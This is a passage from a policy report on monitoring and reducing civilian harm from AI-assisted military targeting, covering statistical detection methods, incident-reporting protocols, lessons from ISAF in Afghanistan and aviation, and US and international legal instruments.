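where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of harmful strikes in the two groups. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and the 80%.

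| Difference to detect | Strikes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% against 2%, with every harmful strike discovered | About 2,300 |
| 1% against 2%, with one harmful strike in five discovered | About 11,700 |
| 1% against 1.5%, with every harmful strike discovered | About 7,700 |
| 14% against 20%, roughly the recorded rates in Somalia | About 610 |

Undercounting makes a difference in harm rates harder to detect. If investigators count only a fifth of cases, true rates of 1% and 2% appear as 0.2% and 0.4%. Better investigations would therefore help such a study more than data from a longer war would.

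At the rate of strikes in Somalia during the two years after Maven arrived there, 2,300 strikes would take about 30 years. American forces in Iran hit that many targets in a week, but they used Maven for almost all of them. A large war can provide enough strikes, but a comparison also requires commanders to keep a group that operates without the software, or at least without one of its functions.

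### Alarms during a campaign

Commanders need to detect problems before thousands of strikes have taken place. They can use a cumulative-sum chart, a method from factory quality control in which staff update a running score after every strike.

Suppose that 1% of strikes normally harm civilians, and staff want to know quickly if this doubles. The score starts at zero. Each harmful strike adds 70 points, each harmless one takes away 1, and the score never falls below zero:

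new score = max(0, old score + points for the latest strike)

Each harmful strike adds 70 points to the score, and every other strike subtracts one. Staff raise the alarm when the score reaches 300. At the normal harm rate of 1%, 100 strikes add 70 points and subtract 99, so the score keeps returning to zero. At 2%, they add 140 and subtract 98, so it tends to climb. Five harmful strikes among 50 would be enough to set off the alarm.

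With these settings, the alarm comes after a little under 600 strikes on average if the rate has doubled. If it hasn't, a false alarm occurs about once in 6,000 strikes. At the average pace of the first 38 days in Iran, 600 strikes take less than two days. If staff learn of only one harmful strike in five, they must adjust the points, and the alarm takes about five times as many strikes.

The chart is faster than a comparison of two groups because it assumes that staff already know the normal rate. Few militaries do, since their own counts of civilian harm are often much too low. Staff should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish that AI is the cause. The unit may have moved from the desert into a city, or a new commander may be accepting more risk.

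They should also decide on the threshold before the campaign, when nobody has an interest in explaining away a bad week. Medical researchers do this routinely. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938*, a small trial of a probiotic, set limits in advance for several illnesses. Among the 30 people who took the probiotic, 29 cases of fever would have halted the trial for a review, but so would just 3 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A military could similarly set a much lower limit for strikes on schools and hospitals than for strikes that only break windows.

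Even with a good chart, a change in deaths is slow to detect, because reports may take weeks to arrive and investigations may take longer. Near misses are more common, and staff learn of many of them the same day. Suppose 10% of proposed strikes contain a serious error that someone catches in time. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 200 strikes in each period, less than a tenth of the number needed to detect a rise in harmful strikes from 1% to 2%. However, a rise in reported near misses can also mean that staff have become better at catching errors or more willing to report them.

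Planted false targets avoid this ambiguity because testers know how many errors they put in. About 200 planted files before and 200 after are usually enough to detect a fall in reviewers' success rate from 90% to 80%. A large headquarters that planted 20 a day would need ten days for each set. These tests cover only the kinds of error testers thought to plant, so staff still need to track actual harm.

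### Harm per strike and total harm

AI could make each strike safer and still increase civilian harm. Suppose a unit carries out 100 strikes a month and two of them harm civilians. With AI, the unit halves the share of harmful strikes to 1% but finds enough targets for 500 strikes a month, so five strikes harm civilians instead of two.

harmful strikes = number of strikes × share that are harmful

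If the number of strikes triples, the share that are harmful has to fall by two-thirds to keep the number of harmful strikes the same. Van Roo's increase from 30 to 80 targets an hour would require a fall of more than 60% if commanders attacked every additional target, and CSIS's tenfold increase would require a fall of 90%. An improvement of 5–8% would be far too small to offset either increase.

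The rate per strike can also fall without making anyone safer. If the unit still carries out its original 100 strikes, 2 of which harm civilians, and adds 100 strikes on isolated radar stations that harm no civilians, the share of harmful strikes drops from 2% to 1% but their number stays the same. Monitors should therefore publish both the rate and the total, broken down by type of target.

Supporters of faster targeting can reply that the additional strikes may shorten a war, or replace artillery and ground assaults that would have killed more people. This is possible, but to show it they would need to count civilian deaths from every kind of attack over the whole campaign, not just air strikes.

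## How reports of harm lead to fewer deaths

Counting deaths and errors saves lives only if someone then changes a record, a model, a rule or an order. The best evidence that armed forces can learn in this way comes from Afghanistan, where in 2008 NATO's force began tracking the civilians it harmed. Civil aviation has been learning from confidential reports for much longer, but only part of its method suits a war.

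### From a report to a correction

Suppose the suspected missile compound at the edge of the town is on tomorrow's strike list. The target database lists it as a depot, and a vision model has labelled two vehicles in the yard as missile carriers. An analyst looks at this morning's image and thinks the vehicles are ambulances. That doubt has to reach people who can stop the strike and correct the database entry and the model.

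A protocol should require a report when anyone suspects that a strike has harmed civilians, catches an error that could have harmed them, doubts a target record, or sees software behave in a way they cannot explain. Suspicion has to be enough because the person who notices a problem can rarely prove it. The table shows a route such a report could take, with suggested deadlines for a fast campaign.

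| Step | Who acts, and how soon | How the report can stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Anyone who notices, at once if the site is on a strike list and otherwise by the end of the shift | Nobody notices, or the person fears blame |
| Hold | The duty officer, within minutes | The officer has no authority to hold a target |
| Sort | A central reporting office, within hours | The report sits in a system the office cannot read |
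| Correct | The agency that owns the record or model, by a set date | No agency accepts ownership |
| Distribute | The reporting office, to every unit and ally using the same data or software | Some units work from offline copies |
| Confirm | Testers, who repeat the original case | Staff close the report without checking that the fix works |

The hold has to come before the investigation, because strikes continue while people investigate. At the average pace of the first 38 days in Iran, American forces would hit about 1,000 more targets during a three-day investigation.

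The wider the suspension, the more senior the person ordering it should be. A duty officer could put one target on hold, a unit commander could switch off vehicle recognition in that unit, and the office that runs the software could withdraw a model version everywhere. Each should be able to act on suspicion, and someone outside the unit planning the strike should approve the restart. Switching off a model can also endanger people, for example, if troops rely on it to spot incoming drones. Commanders could therefore suspend a single function, such as nominating vehicles for attack, and leave the rest running.

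The office should withdraw the faulty version centrally and get confirmation from anyone who holds a separate copy. Emailing all of Maven's users to look out for ambulances would achieve little. The office should also search the logs for every target that version nominated. Targets awaiting attack should go on hold, and those already attacked need a civilian harm assessment.

An AI error may never be reported. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that an unreliable inference can be invisible both to the user and in later reports. An analyst who saw only the label "missile carrier", without the image, would have seen no error to report.

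### NATO's tracking cell in Afghanistan

NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) set up a Civilian Casualty Tracking Cell in 2008. Its original purpose was to counter outside allegations, according to Lewis and Ilachinski. Staff kept a spreadsheet of dates, places, units, types of operation and casualties, and from 2009 analysts used it to look for patterns. In 2011 ISAF expanded the cell into a larger team, whose data influenced orders and pre-deployment training, as Every Casualty's *How civilian casualties were “tracked” in Afghanistan* describes.

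Some patterns led directly to new orders. In July 2009 ISAF's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a tactical directive limiting air strikes on homes. Analysts then found that forces were taking more care over compounds but still bombing gatherings of people in the open, so later guidance covered those too. They also found that some strikes begun in self-defence continued after the danger had passed, without the approval an ordinary attack needs. ISAF told its forces to deal only with the immediate threat unless they had that approval. In January 2011 analysts warned headquarters that the rate of harm was rising in several types of operation. Headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates came back down.

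In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Joint Civilian Casualty Study* (2010), Sarah Sewall, then at Harvard, and Larry Lewis traced why many other reports stalled. A unit that suspected civilian casualties had to send a first report and then a second within eight hours. But an officer estimated that their battalion could assess the results of its air strikes and shelling only 10–15% of the time, so some casualties probably never led to a first report. One counterterrorism task force didn't report to the cell at all. The spreadsheet listed a single Marine unit under six different names, which made it hard to see how many incidents the unit had caused. Another entry recorded five dead Afghan soldiers as civilians.

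Lessons also did not reach the people who needed them. Legal investigations contained the fullest accounts, but lawyers and commanders rarely shared them. The exception was an American air strike in Farah province in May 2009, whose lessons the military deliberately circulated. Of fifty airmen researchers talked to, nearly all knew about Farah, but only four knew of any other air strike that had harmed civilians. The pilot and the ground commander in the Farah strike had not heard any of its lessons.

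The regional command in southern Afghanistan had a better system. A manager there compared units, and when one had an unusually high rate of incidents, he worked with its commanders to find out why. In several cases the command sent its best available expert to train the unit.

### Civilian deaths from 2008 to 2014

*The Strategic Costs of Civilian Harm* (Kolenda, Reid and colleagues, 2016) combines UN counts of deaths from ISAF's air operations with the number of sorties on which aircraft released a weapon. The last column is calculated from these figures.

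| Year | Sorties with a weapon released | Civilian deaths | Deaths per 100 sorties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,050 | 359 | 17.5 |
| 2010 | 2,517 | 171 | 6.8 |
| 2011 | 2,678 | 187 | 7.0 |
| 2012 | 1,975 | 126 | 6.4 |
| 2013 | 1,407 | 118 | 8.4 |
| 2014 | 1,136 | 104 | 9.2 |

Deaths fell by more than half from 2009 to 2010, even though aircraft released weapons on more sorties. At the 2009 rate of deaths per such sortie, about 440 civilians would have died in 2010 instead of 171. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall, although 2009 was a bad year, partly because of Farah and a strike on hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, and an ordinary year often follows a bad one. The UN had counted even more deaths in 2008, 552, and none of the five years after 2009 came close to either year's total.

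The rate stopped improving after 2010 and was higher by 2014. Most of the later decline in deaths reflects fewer strikes.

Kolenda and colleagues also report that the share of civilian deaths caused by ISAF and its Afghan allies fell from 39% in 2008 to 9% in 2012. This exaggerates the improvement, because the share fell partly as a result of insurgents killing more people. Deaths attributed to all pro-government forces still fell by about 60% from 2008 to 2013.

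Civilian casualties from ground operations took longer to fall. The U.S. Department of Defense study found that air operations caused about half as many civilian casualties in the first half of 2010 as in the first half of 2009. But the total number of civilians whom ISAF killed or wounded stayed roughly level from the start of 2009 to mid-2010, because troops shot more people at checkpoints, near convoys and in firefights. There were also many more troops, so casualties fell relative to the size of the force. Lewis and Ilachinski later reported a 20% reduction within the first year, which may refer to a different period.

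ISAF also issued new directives on shootings at checkpoints and convoys. Shortland, Sari and Nader (2019), in *Recounting the Dead*, cite evidence that casualties from these shootings then halved. Their own university-based analysis found that total ISAF-caused casualties fell between 2010 and 2013, though the results differed between air and ground operations. The analysis used ISAF's data, so it has the same gaps as the tracking cell's work.

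### How much credit tracking deserves

Tracking alone was not enough to reduce deaths. The tracking cell started work in 2008, but Kolenda and colleagues saw no appreciable effect by mid-2009. Deaths from air strikes fell after McChrystal's directive, which differed little from earlier ones. Sewall and Lewis attribute its greater effect to McChrystal's constant emphasis on civilian harm.

McChrystal had a strategic reason to care about civilian deaths, because the plan for winning the war depended on the support of Afghan civilians. *From Principle to Practice*, a case study of American strategy in Afghanistan, concludes that the US military seriously tried to reduce the risk from air strikes only when its doctrine called for winning over the population, and that outside demands had little immediate effect. *Air Power, International Organizations, and Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan*,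 however, finds tentative evidence that international organisations made killings from the air less severe. Commanders in a bombing campaign who do not need local support may do much less in response to the same data.

At the same time, ISAF also gained more surveillance aircraft and intelligence analysts, improved its training and worked more with Afghan troops. Sewall and Lewis calculated that incidents of civilian harm were about three times as likely in operations without Afghan partners, although ISAF may have taken partners on easier missions.

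The best evidence for tracking itself comes from cases in which the data showed a pattern and commanders issued an order to address it, such as the warning of January 2011. That case is weaker than it looks, because a rate that has just jumped often falls on its own, and because Lewis and Ilachinski are describing their own organisation's work. But something similar had happened in Iraq, where American forces started tracking civilian casualties in 2004 and recorded 139 deaths and 488 injuries from shootings at checkpoints and convoys between January and July 2005. They changed their tactics, and casualties fell significantly. Despite this experience, they then repeated some of the same errors in Afghanistan, such as firing at vehicles much farther away than self-defence required.

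The Afghan government's experience suggests that tracking civilian harm is not enough if nobody uses the data. It set up its own tracking team in 2012, but the team couldn't analyse incidents or draw lessons from them. Georgette Gagnon, a former head of the UN's human rights work in Afghanistan, told Kolenda and colleagues that "tracking and mitigation are not the same thing." Civilian casualties from Afghan air strikes rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2015, though more flying may explain part of the rise.

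Tracking probably saved lives under commanders who wanted to use it. No one knows how many of the lives saved in Afghanistan were due to tracking and how many to the change of strategy.

### The cost to soldiers

Critics said the directives were getting American soldiers killed. Kolenda and colleagues tested this by comparing American deaths in ground fighting over time, adjusted for the number of troops. The rate rose 19% from 2006 to 2010 and then fell 22% by 2012, ending 7% below where it began. Comparing only 2006 with 2012 makes the reforms look better because it leaves out the peak, which came soon after McChrystal's directive. Kolenda and colleagues attribute the peak to troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. They also note that 60% of American deaths from hostile fire in 2010 were due to improvised explosive devices or suicide bombers, which more permissive rules for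 air strikes would seldom have stopped.

These figures make a large military disadvantage unlikely but can't rule out a small one. Christopher Kolenda also drafted counterinsurgency guidance under McChrystal, so he was partly assessing his own work.

Critics most often cited an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009, in which five American service members, eight Afghan troops and an interpreter died after calls for fire support went unanswered. An Army investigation blamed poor planning and weak leadership in the command post, and the directive would have allowed the support. But some commanders had added their own restrictions. McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, banned such additions in 2010 and stressed the right to self-defence. He also required commanders to verify that no civilians were present before strikes that were neither planned in advance nor in self-defence. Deaths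 per sortie stayed at about the new, lower level.

Sewall and Lewis describe a counterterrorism force that reduced civilian casualties while maintaining or improving its effectiveness. They conclude that forces can often, but not always, do both.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that other airlines would hear about such near misses.

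Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA's analysts can call the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, add the report to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

The FAA cannot use a report to penalise the person who wrote it. If it learns about a violation in some other way, it can put the violation on the pilot's record. But it waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names attached.

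### Learning and punishment in war

A military that copied these rules exactly would protect an analyst who reported nearly approving a strike on a clinic, but not one who reported approving it. Aviation is therefore a useful model for handling near misses, faulty records and strange software behaviour, but civilian deaths need a different procedure.

Militaries also have weaker incentives to report hazards than pilots and airlines do. A pilot who ignores a hazard may die in a crash, and airlines lose customers when passengers die. Civilians killed in a strike usually belong to the other side, and the people who approved the strike may never learn of the deaths. Voluntary reports are unlikely to be enough, so militaries should make reporting of suspected harm compulsory and accept reports from survivors, aid workers and journalists. Anonymity is also harder to protect, because if only three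 people reviewed a target, removing a name from the report hides very little. An office outside the unit's chain of command could keep the original report and circulate only the lesson.

Fear of punishment was an obstacle to full reporting in Afghanistan. Many soldiers and marines told Sewall and Lewis that they would be wary of giving investigators complete information. Units said that legal investigations were not meant to punish anyone, but investigators sometimes read people their rights, and several recent inquiries had recommended reprimands or other penalties.

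Full immunity would be worse, because it would let an officer who knowingly bombed a school escape prosecution by reporting it. A better rule would bar prosecutors from using what a person told the safety office, but let them use the strike log, the video and other witnesses. The safety office could then send out a warning within days, without waiting for a criminal inquiry to finish, instead of restricting the findings as Central Command did after Minab.

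The line is hardest to draw for recklessness. If commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence, as they reportedly did before Minab, their explanation would be valuable for preventing another such strike and could also be evidence of a crime. They might say nothing without protection. If they were protected, prosecutors would still have the warnings, provided the software had logged them.

Military aviation already separates the two purposes. People who provide information to its safety investigations get legal protection. The southern command in Afghanistan also tried a non-punitive review, without legal protection, after coalition troops harmed Afghan forces in late 2009. Staff there thought it worked quickly and well. This is weak evidence that such reviews would work for civilian harm, because it is the staff's own opinion of one case and the victims were allies. ISAF's results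 came mainly from compulsory reports, so the case for confidential reports in targeting still rests largely on the analogy with aviation.

### Proposals for reporting military AI incidents

The Pentagon was planning an AI incident repository in 2023, but its staff could not yet use it, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* (2023). In 2026, members of Congress made three proposals.

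Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would create a repository modelled on aviation safety reporting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* concentrates on the companies that supply AI models. The third proposal is part of the House's annual defence bill, which the House Armed Services Committee approved in June, according to MeriTalk. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises that proposal's terms.

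| | Kelly | Gillibrand | House defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people must or may report | Malfunctions, unexpected behaviour and near misses, including wrong targets that nobody attacked | Theft of models, tampering with data, serious vulnerabilities and dangerous model behaviour | AI that causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, or works outside its approved limits |
| Deadline | Left to the Pentagon | 72 hours or 7 days, depending on the incident | Not in the summary |
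| Protection for reporters | Operators may raise concerns about reliability or screen design without reprisal | Procedures to protect secret and commercial information | A good-faith report alone cannot lead to adverse contract action |

Kelly's bill comes closest to what a targeting staff needs, because it covers near misses and requires the Pentagon to spread the lessons. But it sets no deadline for reports and doesn't give the repository's staff power to suspend anything. Gillibrand's bill would require a named decision-maker with the authority and practical ability to pause a high-risk AI system. Its reporting deadlines may suit the theft of a model, but they are far too slow for a fault that puts civilian buildings on a strike list. Its list of reportable incidents also doesn't mention civilian harm, although the Secretary of Defense could add to the list. The House protection may offer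 contractors less security than they would like, as Wiley Rein points out.

An error like the one at Minab could fall outside all three. If the database is wrong but the software processes it correctly, staff may not think of the result as an AI incident. The rules should explicitly cover the data an AI system uses.

Researchers have suggested ways to fill some of these gaps. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes combining a compulsory repository with a channel that removes reporters' identities. A military could use the repository for suspected civilian harm and the channel for near misses.

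The form itself should take only a few minutes to complete. For the compound in the earlier example, it might contain the following:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| What seems wrong | A site listed as a depot may be a clinic |
| Place and time | Coordinates of the compound; noticed at 14:10 today |
| Evidence and its date | An image from this morning shows ambulances and a queue of people |
| Data and software involved | Target record number, model version, the label "missile carrier" and its score |
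| Harm, or possible harm | None yet; the site is on tomorrow's strike list |
| Action taken | The duty officer put the target on hold at 14:15 |
| Action requested | Correct the record and look for other mislabelled ambulances |
| Reporter's contact details | Kept separately by the reporting office |

The form does not ask who was at fault, because the reporter may not know whether the database, the model or a colleague caused the error. For a suspected death, staff would add the number of casualties and any known victims' names. The reporting office would have to reply by a set date, so staff could not just file away a warning like the 2019 note about the Minab school.

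## Who must monitor, and who can enforce it

A reporting office needs staff, money and the power to put a target on hold, and a new defence minister may be able to take all three away. Treaties and national laws bind a military until states or a legislature change them. A policy lasts only as long as the responsible minister wants it to, and a voluntary pledge has no legal force.

No treaty expressly requires an armed force to record its use of AI in a strike or to assess afterwards how many civilians the strike killed. The duty to verify targets in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I comes closest, and most states accept its core as binding even on countries that haven't ratified the treaty. Most of the detailed duties are in national law and policy, and the American ones are the best documented.

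| Instrument | Status | What it requires | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binding on states that have ratified it | A legal review of each new weapon, means or method of warfare | The states that are parties to it |
| US laws of 2018 and 2022 on civilian casualties | Binding on the Pentagon | A policy that meets set criteria, an official to oversee it, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | Congress |
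| Instruction 3000.17 | Pentagon policy | Procedures for preventing, assessing and responding to civilian harm | The Secretary of Defense, within the limits of the 2018 law |
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon policy | Testing and senior approval of autonomous weapons | The Secretary of Defense |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Voluntary pledge | Legal reviews, testing, training and records for military AI | Each state can ignore it |

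### Weapons reviews under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the results. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

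Lawyers disagree about whether the article covers AI decision-support systems. These systems don't injure anyone by themselves, and a duty to review every map and database would overwhelm the few lawyers who do this work. But "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", and software that nominates buildings for attack affects who dies. A sensible test is whether a wrong output could put a civilian on a strike list. This test would require a review of Maven's target nominations but not of software that schedules aircraft maintenance.

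Article 36 mainly covers whether a weapon is unlawful by design or in its expected use. Even a careful review would probably have approved Maven, because staff can use it lawfully. The outdated record of the Minab school was a fault in the data, which reviewers of the software might never have examined.

Updates also complicate weapons reviews. A review of a missile can remain valid for decades, but a vendor may replace an AI model several times a year. The usual view is that a state must repeat the review after a change that significantly alters how a weapon works, but nobody has settled how large a change to a model must be to require a new review. A military could decide this in advance by requiring one whenever it adds a type of target, starts using the system for a new purpose or replaces the model, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude in 2026.

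Reviewers also depend on test results. Human Rights Watch warns that simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways an AI system can fail, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It wants states to stop using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until they have better safeguards, including human control that accounts for how much users can handle. Existing law does not ban using AI in this way.

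### Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions and retest them after significant changes. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

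The directive doesn't define how much judgement is appropriate, and it largely leaves out decision-support software because a person formally selects the target when it is used. This is a serious gap, since most of the known AI-assisted strikes relied on such software. A bill from the House Armed Services Committee would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, who called this a "big change".

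The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed, though China and Russia have not. Its commitments cover much of a monitoring protocol. States should train staff to recognise automation bias, keep AI systems auditable, test them throughout their use and be able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. However, the declaration has no inspections, reporting deadlines or penalties. Human Rights Watch argues that abstract talk of "responsibility" can obscure duties states already have under international law. Parliaments and journalists can still use the declaration as a list of promises to compare with a government's conduct.

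### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. A group of government experts adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, and passed it to a review conference in Geneva that November.

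Most states taking part wanted to negotiate a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened over the last night. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts of this proposal. By 3:30 the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". Løvold favours a treaty, but the final text supports this account.

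The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The ICRC has the better case, because Russia and the United States can still veto a binding text in 2028.

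Even a strong treaty might do little to improve monitoring. The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a treaty would probably not cover Maven or Lavender. States discussed AI in targeting more broadly in Geneva in June 2026, but only informally. Early in 2026, some participants complained that the draft on autonomous weapons no longer contained agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks.

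### The American civilian-harm programme

In August 2022, after press investigations of strikes in Kabul, Syria and elsewhere, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan with 133 actions to complete by September 2025. Commands would employ specialists to map where civilians lived, challenge mistaken identifications and assess reports of harm. Instruction 3000.17, issued in December 2023, made much of this standing policy. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was to train the commands and collect lessons.

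The Pentagon had hired more than 160 people for this work by the end of 2024, according to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, whose author works for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found progress by February 2025 but also serious weaknesses that predated the cuts. The steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and only five of the ten combatant commands the inspectors examined had drafted their own policies.

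The Pentagon had also rejected a recommendation from Congress's audit office in 2024 to set goals and measures for the plan's effects. As a result, it is hard to say how many lives the programme saved or would have saved. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites current and former officials who said the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the following year. Their view is plausible, since the specialists' tasks included finding errors like the one at Minab, but they offer no estimate.

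In early 2025 Hegseth asked senior commanders to choose between cutting the civilian protection programme's staff by 65%, keeping a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65% cut as the least damaging option, and two rejected all three. Central Command argued for keeping its full staff of 16, warning of "an increased risk of target misidentification" if the programme shrank, according to a memo quoted in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026).

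The cuts went well beyond the mildest option. Just Security reports that 10% of the original staff remain and that the Center shrank from nearly 40 people to seven. A letter released by the Office of Senator Luján (2026) says that specialists also left the teams that develop targets and that Joint Special Operations Command lost its entire civilian-harm office. Admiral Cooper confirmed to the Senate that Central Command's office had shrunk from ten people to one. The figure of 16 may be higher because it includes vacant posts, but neither source explains the difference.

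The Army also stopped funding a data platform that was due to open in October 2025. It would have given commands a standard way to report and record incidents of harm, and the Center was relying on it for three of its nine legal tasks.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Officials have given several explanations for the cuts. Officials told Rose and Allam that Hegseth considered the focus on protecting civilians "woke" and incompatible with "maximum lethality". An Army official quoted in *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) called the Center's absorption into other offices streamlining, while another called it "strategic sidelining". Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that an Army official denied the Center had been singled out for cuts but acknowledged that the administration had made eliminating it a priority. The Pentagon was then considering cutting its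 civilian workforce by 5–8%, which cannot account for a 90% cut to one programme.

Cooper's reason, according to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut*, was that the nine people who had left Central Command's office were helping the command move "from compliance to culture" and were still working to reduce civilian casualties. Spreading specialists among the planners could work, because a separate office makes it easy for everyone else to treat civilian harm as that office's job. But someone still has to assess reports of harm. When Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked whether the command had looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian hospitals and schools, Cooper said it had not.

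Military officials told the inspector general that losing the programme would also waste munitions on the wrong targets and endanger American troops. By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering a partial restoration. The following month, a multinational group on protecting civilians met at NATO headquarters. The United States had co-founded the effort but sent no delegation, according to *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026).

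### What is still legally in force

The action plan was only a policy, and work on it has largely stopped, but the laws behind the programme still apply. The 2018 law requires the Pentagon to have a senior civilian who develops its policy on civilian casualties and oversees compliance. The policy must provide for uniform records, investigations, lessons learned and a public way to report harm. The 2022 law requires the Secretary of Defense to operate the Center. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal that requirement, but it was still in force a year later. Instruction 3000.17 also remains in force, though officials were due to finish reviewing it by the end of 2026.

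The Pentagon's Under Secretary for Policy, Elbridge Colby, argues that the department complies with both laws because it has appointed the senior official and the Center still has full-time staff. The inspector general rejected this argument because the laws require the work to be done as well as the positions to be filled. The department does not satisfy them if the official doesn't oversee compliance or the Center is too small to do its tasks.

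Representative Adam Smith told the Army Secretary, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" (quoted in Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). The inspector general wrote more cautiously that the department "may not comply" with its own instruction. Compliance is unclear for at least one duty, receiving reports of casualties from the public. After American forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars found that Southern Command had no mechanism for receiving such reports, and the Pentagon told Airwars to send them to the Center, The Intercept (2026) reported. The public could therefore submit reports, but only to an office that had lost most of its staff.

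### The defence acts for 2026 and 2027

Congress's annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 became law in December 2025. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, of the Institute for Law & AI, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many meant to speed up adoption. They consider two provisions most notable for oversight. One creates a steering committee on advanced AI, and the other requires a standard framework for assessing the models the Pentagon uses. The framework could require developers to share comparable error rates within the department. As they describe them, neither provision requires staff to log AI use in a strike or find out whether a strike killed civilians.

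Just Security reports that Congress also provided $11.6 million for civilian-harm work in fiscal 2026, about 16% of the $72.8 million the Pentagon had once estimated it needed. Congress labelled the money "conflict operations analysis", and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has spent it on civilian-harm work. The Pentagon's request for 2027 appears to contain nothing for the programme.

For fiscal 2027, the House committee's bill would extend Directive 3000.09 and create the reporting scheme for AI incidents. The Senate committee's version, approved on 10 June, emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). These provisions will create duties only if they are included in the final act. Putting the extension of the directive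 into law would be a gain, because a later Secretary could not simply drop it.

### Israel and the Netherlands

Israel's military set up a fact-finding mechanism in 2014, after an official commission recommended better ways to examine suspected violations. Officers from outside the chain of command under examination gather evidence and pass it to the Military Advocate General, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The mechanism can be fast. On 1 April 2024, Israeli drones killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza. Within four days, the military admitted misidentifying them, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders.

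That case involved foreign victims and intense pressure from allied governments. Most cases have moved much more slowly and ended without charges. The mechanism reviewed hundreds of incidents from the 2014 Gaza war, but the only known convictions were of soldiers who stole money. The Military Advocate General also advises commanders on the law of targeting, so the office may have to decide whether to investigate a strike that followed its own advice.

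The Netherlands relies more on outsiders. Civilian prosecutors review its forces' use of weapons and decide whether to investigate. But after the Dutch strike on Hawija in 2015, the government didn't publicly acknowledge responsibility until journalists exposed its role in 2019. Parliament had received incorrect information. An independent commission, which did not report until January 2025, criticised the defence ministry for relying too heavily on its allies' intelligence and investigations.

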